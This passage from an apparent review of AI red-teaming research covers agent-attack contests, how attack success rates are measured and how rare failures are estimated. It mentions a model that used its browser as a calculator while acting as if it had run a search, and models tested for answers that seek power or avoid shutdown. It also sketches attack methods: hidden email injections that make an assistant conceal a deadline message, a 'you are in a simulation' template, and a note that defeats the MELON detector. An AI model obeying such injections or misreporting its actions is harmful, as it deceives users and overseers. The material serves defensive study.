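For one month in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from the leading companies. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a specific rule that contestants tried to make the agent break. In one, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and contestants tried to get it to buy a gun. An automated judge ruled on each entry, and contestants could appeal to human experts from the British and American AI institutes. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of breaks, speed, and being first.

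*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on this contest, reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. How vulnerable the agents seem depends on the measure. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper's overall attack success rate is 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, which can presumably contain many attempts. Contestants also broke every model on every type of behavior they targeted. Injections hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

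The organizers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that were not in the contest. A single attack was enough to break a model on 20% to 60% of the behaviors. With ten attacks, the figure approached 100% for most models.

A later contest covered only indirect prompt injection and also required that the attack leave no sign in the agent's final reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The contest lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and used 41 scenarios, 37 of which are covered in the main results. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The attack counts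 only if the assistant marks the message as read and then gives the user a normal-looking summary.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

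The attacks that worked on the strongest model also transferred best to other models. When the organizers replayed 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A company looking for widespread weaknesses might therefore learn more from a few dozen attacks that work on a well-defended model than from thousands that work on a weak one.

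The total of 8,648 also includes a lot of repetition. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but counted reworded attacks as new. One contestant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all telling the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. That template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This is the same problem that He and colleagues found in automated attackers. The prizes may encourage it, because a contestant paid per break has good reason to reuse a template that works.

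Reflection AI lists five further rounds of the contest between early 2026 and August. The next round, in October, was Gray Swan's largest contest, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week. Contestants may use their own AI agents, but Kahn reports that a human has to direct them, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

### Why the same model gets different scores

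An attack success rate depends on the whole test, including the judge, the attackers and the number of tries they had. Published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from almost zero to nearly two-thirds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the rates from Gray Swan's separate benchmark, and the others come from the contest on indirect injection.

| What the test counted | Result for Opus 4.5 |
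|---|---|
| All attempts by contestants | 0.5% |
| Replays of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| One try with a "very strong" attack (Gray Swan benchmark) | 4.7% |
| Ten tries (Gray Swan benchmark) | 33.6% |
| Contest scenarios that anyone broke at least once | 35.1% |
| One hundred tries (Gray Swan benchmark) | 63% |

The benchmark figures also show that tries are not independent. If each try had a separate 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed 1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38% of the time, close to the actual result. With a hundred tries, the figure would be 99%, far above the actual 63%. Attacks evidently succeed within a few tries in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often they are repeated. Extrapolating from a single-try rate will therefore overestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

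The judging rules also affect the measured success rate. In the indirect injection contest, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those cases, so its official rate was 8.5%. A second AI scored concealment from 0 to 10, and the organizers set the passing mark at 7 based on earlier contests, without tuning it on the new data.

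The setting also affects how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Adding the safeguards lowered the 78.6% rate to 57.1%.

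Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Reflection AI reports Shade's results for Beam as both the share of attempts that work and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. In the cyberattack and influence operation scenarios, attempts rarely worked, but at least one worked in most scenarios. Gray Swan bases each cyber scenario on a technique from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, so the attacker's aims come from records of real intrusions, while Shade writes the prompts.

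The most useful figure depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The retailer's fraud group has 50 emails, so the rate for a single try would greatly understate the risk and the rate for 200 tries would overstate it.

Even a long run of failed attacks does not rule out success by a new method. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed an open challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and warned that a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for more attempts of the same kind.

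Comparisons between models in the same test are more reliable than the absolute figures, and they show progress. In Schneier's figures, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best model from another company. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

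### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak that produced help with biological weapons took about 40 times as much expert effort on the later model. But AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

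Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second. The team used a public attack it already knew on the first model, so the comparison is partly between applying a known method and discovering a new one. A team that started from nothing might have seen a smaller increase. A real attacker would probably also have needed about 10 minutes for the first model, because the public attack was available to everyone.

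The improvement is also narrow. On one model, AISI needed about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to money and effort spent on particular dangers, for example on separate classifiers that monitor conversations, and very little to the models' growing intelligence. He calls time a "pretty rough metric" and expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defenses improve.

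Automation may make expert hours an even rougher measure of how much effort an attack takes. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching, computing expenses and the number of queries may matter more than an expert's time, and an AI company has at least some chance of noticing an account that sends thousands of refused requests.

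### From a successful attack to actual harm

None of these measures captures uplift. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Testers can grade answers more strictly. In Shade's biological scenarios, an answer passes only if it earns at least 13 of 18 points for specific content, such as the complete workflow and a plan for checking the result. This rules out vague or partial answers, but an AI still judges the text, and no one tries to carry out the instructions.

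Prompt injection is closer to real harm, because the agent itself does the damage. If an assistant hides an email about a contract deadline, its user may miss the deadline, and the attacker needs no further skill. However, contestants in the indirect injection contest could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find out much of this first, which is why Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

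Supporters of open-ended probing can reply that time and cost are obstacles for real attackers too. A model that takes an expert seven hours to break will deter some people who would have spent ten minutes, whatever their goal. Some evidence suggests that breaking models has become harder for amateurs. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said that in 2024 clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. He told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. However, his company sells such testing, and he attributed the change partly to attacks on agents needing more technical preparation than attacks on chatbots.

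The reply is convincing for casual misuse but less so for the most dangerous attackers. Seven hours is one working day, which would hardly discourage a group prepared to spend months on a weapon. The work also falls mainly on whoever finds the jailbreak first. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can just paste it in, at least until the company blocks it.

An attacker may not need a jailbreak if a model's weights are public. Davies notes that safeguards have improved much less where attackers can alter the model directly and remove its protections. Beam's weights are public, so its resistance to Shade's 200 attempts is weak evidence about what someone could do with a downloaded copy.

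## What the theory of testing predicts

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, and a success rate shows how easy it is to trigger, but a company still has to work out how much safer fixing the failure makes its system. Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, and some worked out when a test that finds more faults than another leaves a worse product.

### Testing by expected use and hunting for faults

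*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared two ways of testing a program. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random, in the proportions expected in real use. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to break the program. Most companies preferred debug testing, but nobody had shown that it produced more reliable software.

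Frankl and colleagues asked how often a program would still fail in use after its programmers had fixed every fault found in testing. Suppose failure *i* occurs in a share qᵢ of ordinary runs, and each test has a chance dᵢ of triggering it. After T tests, the expected failure rate is the sum of qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ over all failures. In operational testing dᵢ equals qᵢ, because the tests resemble ordinary runs, so the most common failures tend to turn up first. If a program has only one failure, debug testing is better than operational testing whenever d is greater than q. With many failures it can do much worse, because of what Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", in which the tester keeps finding and fixing faults that users almost never encounter and the program hardly improves.

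In one of their examples, a program has a common failure that affects 1% of runs and five rare ones that affect 0.1% each. The developer can run six tests and wants to cut the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less. The debug tester has a 50% chance of catching each rare failure, and finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for the operational tester. But the operational tester reaches the target more often (5.8% of the time against 4.1%), because all of the operational tester's six tests can catch the common failure and only one of the debug tester's can. Debug testing still gives a slightly lower failure rate on average (1.24% against 1.44%), so the choice depends on whether the developer cares about the average or the target.

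Emulation is closer to operational testing, since it tries to reproduce what a particular attacker is likely to do, and open-ended probing is closer to debug testing. Emulation matches operational testing only loosely, because an emulation team runs a few planned attacks instead of thousands of randomly drawn tests. The team also has to guess how the attacker behaves, whereas a company can record how its customers use a product.

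OpenAI has applied operational testing to its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 92% of cases where the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. Tests using prompts chosen because they had caused misbehavior before predicted the direction correctly in 54% of cases, little better than chance.

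The simulation was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its largest error was for a misbehavior in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as predicted.

Very rare failures are also a problem for this method. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Frankl and colleagues concluded that for failures this rare, only debug testing offers any hope of improvement, but that it cannot show whether the improvement has happened.

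### How much risk a test removes

Frankl and colleagues ranked failures only by how often they occur and left out how much damage they do. A red team looking for dangerous misuse has to include the damage. The expected loss from a failure is the number of times it is likely to cause harm over some period, multiplied by the average harm. The risk that a test removes is then

R = Σ Lᵢ × dᵢ

where Lᵢ is the expected loss from failure *i* if nobody fixes it, and dᵢ is now the chance that the whole exercise finds the failure and the company fixes it.

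In an invented example, a system has 22 failures. Failure A is a route that attackers already use, and failure C is severe but unforeseen. The other 20 are minor jailbreaks. The losses could be in millions of dollars.

| | Expected loss | Chance that emulation finds it | Chance that probing finds it | Loss removed by emulation | Loss removed by probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 50 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 45 | 15 |
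| Twenty minor jailbreaks | 0.1 each | 0.1 each | 0.8 each | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Failure C | 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 152 | | | 46.2 | 36.6 |

Probing finds 16.5 failures on average and emulation finds 2.9, yet emulation removes more of the expected loss. Sixteen of the failures probing finds are minor jailbreaks, which together account for a loss of only 1.6. A company that judged its red team by the number of findings would wrongly choose probing.

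The ranking depends heavily on failure C. Each additional unit of expected loss from C adds 0.2 to the loss probing removes but only 0.01 to the loss emulation removes, so probing removes more in total once C's expected loss passes about 150. Neither exercise can measure C's expected loss. A probing team that finds C learns only that it is possible, and still has to estimate how many people would exploit it and how much damage they would do.

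Doing both exercises is better than doing either one twice. If they succeed or fail independently, one of each removes 68.9, compared with 63.4 for two rounds of probing and 51.9 for two rounds of emulation. In practice a repeat would probably add even less, because a team tends to miss the same things again. In Frankl and colleagues' model, a company that can do very little testing does better by concentrating on the failure that contributes most to the total. Smaller failures become worth looking for as the number of tests grows.

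The formula also treats each expected loss as fixed, which is doubtful when attackers can choose among several routes. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that a similar formula, used to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure against terrorists, could misdirect resources. In the example, the minor jailbreaks may cause little loss only because failure A works better for attackers. Both exercises almost always leave at least one minor jailbreak unfixed. If attackers who lose A can still do about a third of the same damage through an unfixed jailbreak, emulation's advantage disappears. The case for emulation is therefore strongest when the known attackers have no good substitute for the route it closes.

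### Estimating the chance of a new failure

Testers cannot put a value on failures they have not found, but they can estimate how likely the next attempt is to reveal a new type. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, took the method from ecology, where researchers who collect insects in a rain forest want to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species they have not yet caught. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

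U = f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once and n is the number of insects caught. For a red team, the species are types of failure. If 2,000 attempts reveal 40 types, 12 of them only once, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

The estimate works because failures seen once are about as rare as those still unseen. A type of failure that occurs with probability p on each attempt goes unseen in n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type. The expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types of failure, and dividing it by n gives almost the total chance of finding a new type on the next attempt. The tester does not need to know how many types exist.

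The estimate can be far too high when one attempt reveals many types at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run of a program reaches an area containing about a thousand pieces of code that no earlier run had touched. The formula then gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain anything seen only once, which gives 3/100. A red team that finds a universal jailbreak would need the same correction.

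Testers also tend to check the estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence limit unreliable. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit that stays valid whenever the tester stops. They sorted the failures in records of real coding-agent sessions into 538 categories and tried the limit on those records. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify even the modest claim that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. The result depends on how finely the tester divides failures into types.

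The estimate does not account for severity, so failure C would count the same as one minor jailbreak. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### Forecasting rare behaviors

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict whether a particular behavior that worries a company, but has not appeared in its tests, will appear when many more people use the model. Because a model's answers vary, a prompt that it nearly always refuses may still work once in a million tries. The researchers call a prompt's chance of working its elicitation probability.

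Jones and colleagues measure it for each prompt in a small test set, then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n reaches, they assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

and estimate the constants c and k from those ten values. Suppose the best prompt in a hundred works once in 10⁶ tries, and the best in a thousand works once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. The best prompt in 10,000 should then work about once in 460 tries, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60.

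The researchers had a model write prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, so they did not count responses that gave the same information in other words.

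The method also worked for misaligned behavior, at least on multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues tested a model under 100,000 sets of standing instructions, asking it to choose between actions, some of which involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. A model may behave differently when it acts as an agent than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

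*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a related method. It used 30% of a collection of 7,725 harmful queries to predict the worst results in the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because the queries came from the same collection and many were paraphrases of one another. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training agents so that forecasts of their worst failures become more accurate.

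### When attackers adapt

Both the Good–Turing estimate and these forecasts assume that test prompts and future prompts are drawn independently from the same source. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between testing and use if the tester knows exactly what it is. But they call the problem "hopeless" when the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt.

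Real attackers adapt to the model's replies, so their chance of success can rise as they go. Software testers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs, when these build on inputs that reached new code. Böhme (2018) found that the Good–Turing estimate performed reasonably well with one such fuzzer. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that standard estimates substantially understate the risk when the search adapts. A tester who trusted those estimates might stop a test that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

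Attackers also reuse whatever works. In the forecasting example, an ordinary user would almost never send the best prompt in 100,000, which works once in 60 tries. An attacker who finds it can send it 200 times and has a 97% chance of at least one success. If the attacker then publishes it, other people will send it too, and it will become more common than one prompt in 100,000.

Red teams can adapt their attacks too, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that an adaptive search doesn't show how likely a failure is in normal use. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can turn up behavior too rare ever to matter, or miss a common failure by searching in the wrong place.

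Eshra and colleagues try to estimate the probability of extreme cases while searching for them. Their program generates artificial prompts at random, keeps the 10% that produce the worst behavior, explores similar prompts, and repeats. If it takes three steps to reach the behavior of interest, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. They tested this on excessively long and repetitive answers. The probability applies only to their artificial prompts, so it can be used to compare models but not to predict how often real users will see the behavior.

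These estimates are therefore least reliable for determined misuse, where a more skilled or patient attacker can do much better than the testers did. They are more useful for misaligned behavior in everyday work. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug does not keep rewording the request until the agent cheats, so past conversations are a reasonable guide to future ones if the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.

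## Experiments comparing narrow and broad instructions

The formulas in the previous section give a red team a fixed chance of finding each failure, but that chance depends partly on what the organizers tell the team to look for. Feffer and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the instructions.

A review of 228 published exercises and methods shows why measuring the effect of naming a harm precisely calls for an experiment. Human testers carried out 38 of them, and the other 190 were automated. Instructions for people tend to name a field, such as healthcare, and often forbid certain actions. Instructions for AI attackers usually ask for harmful behavior in general and tell the model to ignore legal and ethical limits. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may share almost no instructions, so comparing their results cannot isolate that effect.

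### Forty-five versions of the same task

Feffer and colleagues started with the instructions from five real exercises for human testers. These included Anthropic's 2022 request to make an AI behave badly, the rules of the spring 2025 contest on AI agents, and a guide for security professionals attacking computer systems. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each of the five for every combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of precision, producing 45 sets.

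The same model then wrote 100 attack prompts from each set and refined them with PAIR, the automated loop described earlier. The researchers used these prompts to run 22,500 attacks on five models with public weights and got 20,812 usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Kind of harm | Broad | Middle | Precise |
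|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Any physical harm: 14.6% | Loss of life: 13.1% | Loss of life, with making ricin as the example: 12.5% |
| Autonomy | Any loss of control over one's decisions, identity or work: 19.2% | Misuse of intellectual property: 18.9% | The same, with copying a long passage from a novel as the example: 15.3% |
| Psychological | Any damage to mental health: 20.7% | Self-harm: 16.0% | Self-harm, with injuring oneself with a knife as the example: 22.7% |
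| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Success for physical harm and autonomy (here meaning people's control over their own lives, not an AI acting on its own) fell with each increase in precision. The overall rate recovered at the highest level only because of the results for psychological harm.

### Why precision can backfire

The first of two reasons Feffer and colleagues give is that a precise instruction may direct the attacker to a topic on which the target is especially likely to refuse. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with making ricin, a deadly poison, whereas an attacker told only to look for physical harm can drift toward requests that models refuse less often. The clearest case is GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets. Attacks seeking physical harm from it succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions, 5.1% at the middle level and 5.3% with ricin as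 the example.

The second reason is that a narrow target leaves fewer things to try. A chatbot can undermine a person's control over their life in many ways, but there are few ways to get it to recite a novel. Against the small model Mistral-7B-v0.1, the success rate on autonomy fell from 23.8% to 13.8% and then to 9.7%.

The first reason could also explain why psychological harm is different, if the models' safeguards are weaker for questions about self-harm than for questions about ricin. At the most precise level, 12.1% of the psychological harm attacks on GLM-5.2 did succeed, more than twice the rate for physical harm. But the researchers came up with these explanations after seeing the results.

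Individual models also did not all follow the average trend. The decline for physical harm comes from only two of the five targets. With two others, the most precise instructions did better than the broad ones (15.7% against 11.5% for Mistral-Small), and with the fifth there was no difference. The margin of error for a single model is roughly two to four percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance, but the drop for GLM-5.2 is too large to be explained that way.

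Each kind of harm also had only one middle category and one specific example, so the experiment can't separate the effect of precision from the effect of choosing ricin or copyright. If the specific physical harm had been something models seldom refuse to discuss, such as an extreme diet, precision might have raised the success rate.

The experiment counted every success equally, which matters most for choosing a red-teaming method. With broad instructions, an attacker could succeed by getting advice that might lead to a minor injury, but a working recipe for ricin would matter far more. Under the formula for the risk a test removes, finding failures with ten times the expected loss would far outweigh a fall in the success rate from 14.6% to 12.5%. The experiment also measured the share of prompts that worked rather than the number of different failures they revealed.

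### Examples, definitions and length

Other features of the instructions seemed to matter more than precision. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the original instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition draws a boundary and may trigger refusals. Short and long instructions led to higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium-length ones (14.9%).

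This evidence is weaker than the evidence on precision because the researchers compared existing texts instead of adding or removing examples and definitions. The two original texts that had examples differ in many other ways from the three that didn't. One of those three was the guide for attacking computer systems, which may be a poor starting point for getting harmful text out of a chatbot.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a leading proprietary model, first as a target and then as the attacker. Precision had a statistically significant effect both times. But with the stronger attacker, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer significant once the analysis controlled for other differences among the five texts. Length had no significant effect when the proprietary model was the target.

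Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of model to test, but this holds only among models that are about equally easy to attack. Among the five original targets, switching from one kind of harm to another typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and switching models changed them by about 1.31. Adding the proprietary model as a sixth target raised the figure for switching models to about 5.7.

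Their practical advice is still sound despite these doubts. Rewriting instructions takes very little effort compared with building a stronger attacker, and a company that finds few failures of some kind should check whether it asked for them. They also recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the exact wording could help attackers.

### Assigned tasks for human testers

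All the attackers in that experiment were language models, and people may respond to instructions differently. An earlier Google project, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), gives some evidence about human testers. In it, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program generated each tester's task by combining up to five settings: the safety rule to break, how aggressively to attack, the chatbot's supposed purpose, the demographic group to target, and a topic the tester chose.

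Weidinger and colleagues assigned tasks to their testers to get even coverage. Testers who can try anything tend to return to familiar subjects and easy successes, so adding more testers may only produce more of the same. To see whether the tasks helped, the researchers compared their conversations with Anthropic's from 2022 and with those from an event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where testers had more freedom. They also included conversations that ordinary users of a Google system had flagged for undesirable model behavior. A program sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 groups by similarity, and reviewers labeled the groups. The following shares come from their counts.

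| Source | Most common subjects | Share in its three largest groups | Share in the two groups most common among flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender stereotypes, racism, medicine | 56% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts, sexual or creative writing, crime | 52% | 0.6% |
| DEF CON | AI training and refusals, personal data, passwords | 43% | 0.7% |
| Flagged by users | Advice, software and images, refusals | 55% | 44% |

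Open instructions did not clearly produce broader coverage. Anthropic's conversations were about as concentrated as STAR's, and DEF CON's were somewhat more spread out. The main difference was that STAR's organizers had chosen the subjects its testers concentrated on, while the other testers concentrated on subjects nobody had planned.

The last column is more worrying for both approaches. Advice and software accounted for 44% of the conversations that users flagged but about 1% of those in each red-teaming exercise. Many of the flagged conversations may have involved only a bad recommendation or faulty code. Still, someone looking for misaligned behavior in everyday work would want to examine advice and software, which testers whose job was to attack the model rarely did.

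These were existing collections, gathered at different times from different models, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. The sorting program may also have responded to differences in writing style. STAR's testers could not upload files, which helps explain why they produced none of the conversations about software and images.

Assigning settings at random also meant that testers covered many combinations of race and gender. This revealed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than its separate results for race and gender would suggest. A free search might have found a few such examples without showing a pattern.

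STAR also tested an idea close to emulation. The researchers expected people to know the slurs and stereotypes used against their own group, and so to attack it more like a real bigot would. Members of each group made half of the attacks on it, but their attacks were not significantly more successful than those by outsiders. Group membership made more difference to how people judged the results. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders.

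### Attacking in the role of a particular user

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker write as a particular character. The attacker was based on RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests to cover many combinations of risk category and attack style, much as MAP-Elites fills its grid. Some characters were expert red-teamers with a motive and relevant skills, and others were ordinary users with details such as age, religion and wealth. Some versions used one character throughout, and others invented new characters to suit each request.

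The table gives averages over six target models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The variety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts have fewer words in common.

| Character | Success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Expert: political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Experts invented by the program | 22.3% | 0.632 |
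| User: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| User: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Users invented by the program | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Deng and colleagues infer that motives and goals raise the success rate, while details of a person's life add variety. Most of the table fits this, but they did not vary these features one at a time. The expert characters had useful skills as well as motives, and the historical revisionist specialized in moving requests into an earlier era. Historical scenarios were already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles and were common in its successful prompts. The revisionist may have done well mainly because it applied this effective trick to every request.

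Playing a role also differs greatly from adversary emulation. GPT-4o wrote in the voice of the stay-at-home mother, but nothing limited the attacker's skill, time or money to what she would have. One successful attack was a request for convincing arguments for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. This may be a useful test of whether a safeguard depends on who seems to be asking, but it does not show what real mothers ask chatbots or how often. The variety score has the same weakness that He and colleagues found in other automated attackers, since new wording can hide the reuse of an old technique.

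The researchers also watched 11 industry professionals use the method. Ten based a character on themselves. Some went further when they wrote about a fictional third person, because writing "I" made them hold back. One participant said most of the resulting prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it.

Participants who revised their prompts most tended to have the most successes, and those who wrote the most characters tended to have fewer. One participant wrote four characters, made nine further edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote more characters than anyone else, made three edits and never succeeded. With 11 participants, this is only a hint that an accurate profile may contribute less to success than adapting an attack after it fails.

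### Repeating known attacks and adapting new ones

A much larger effect appears when attackers can adapt to a defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* covers 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had scored almost perfectly in their developers' own tests. Those tests generally used a fixed collection of known attacks or a standard attack program not adjusted to the defense. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, instead chose an attack to suit each defense and let it improve by trial and error.

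The cleanest comparisons test fixed and adaptive attacks on the same set of tasks. The defense Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material to keep the agent focused on it, and another defense, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Even the most resistant of four programs that screen for injected instructions let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

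Tests of one defense, MELON, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing how the defense works. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarize what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material as containing injected instructions. An attacker that had no information about this method succeeded 76% of the time, while one that did reached 95% by adding a note telling any system that was only summarizing the text to ignore the instructions.

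A team that only copies the wording of attacks from published reports is running a fixed test, which many of these defenses would have passed. To emulate an adversary, the team also needs to revise its attacks as the attacker would. MITRE's guidance on emulation allows this.

However, the adaptive attackers had far more resources than most criminals. The researchers gave them large amounts of computing power and, for attacks on screening programs, the program's confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to know whether the defenses could fail, not how much effort it would take. The retailer's fraud group, with 50 emails and no access to such scores, would probably do better than the fixed attacks and worse than the adaptive ones. The researchers say screening programs are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. An emulation exercise can show whether a defense is good enough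 for a particular threat if the team has judged the attacker's patience and skill correctly.

### People and automated attackers

The same project compared automated attacks with human ones through an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. Participants often had less information about the system than the program did. Because the comparison combines the results of all participants, it shows that a crowd can find attacks a single program misses, but it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program at finding them.

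Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached the opposite conclusion. They work for Dreadnode, a security company that develops automated red-teaming tools. They analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of its practice site on 30 challenges, most of which involved getting a protected model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

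Two of their examples show what each method is good at. In one challenge, a chatbot guarded a database table named "concessions". An automated attacker failed 613 times before it got the contents by asking for "confessions". In another, a person extracted a long secret code in only 12 attempts by asking the chatbot for the answer to a riddle without the riddle itself.

The gap in success rates probably exaggerates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and those able to write an attack program may have been more skilled or determined. Mulla and colleagues also had to guess who was using automation, partly from the number of requests. They labeled any session with 10 or fewer requests as manual, so people who tried a challenge briefly and gave up usually counted as failures of the manual method. However, people had more reason to automate when a challenge was hard, which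 biases the comparison against automation.

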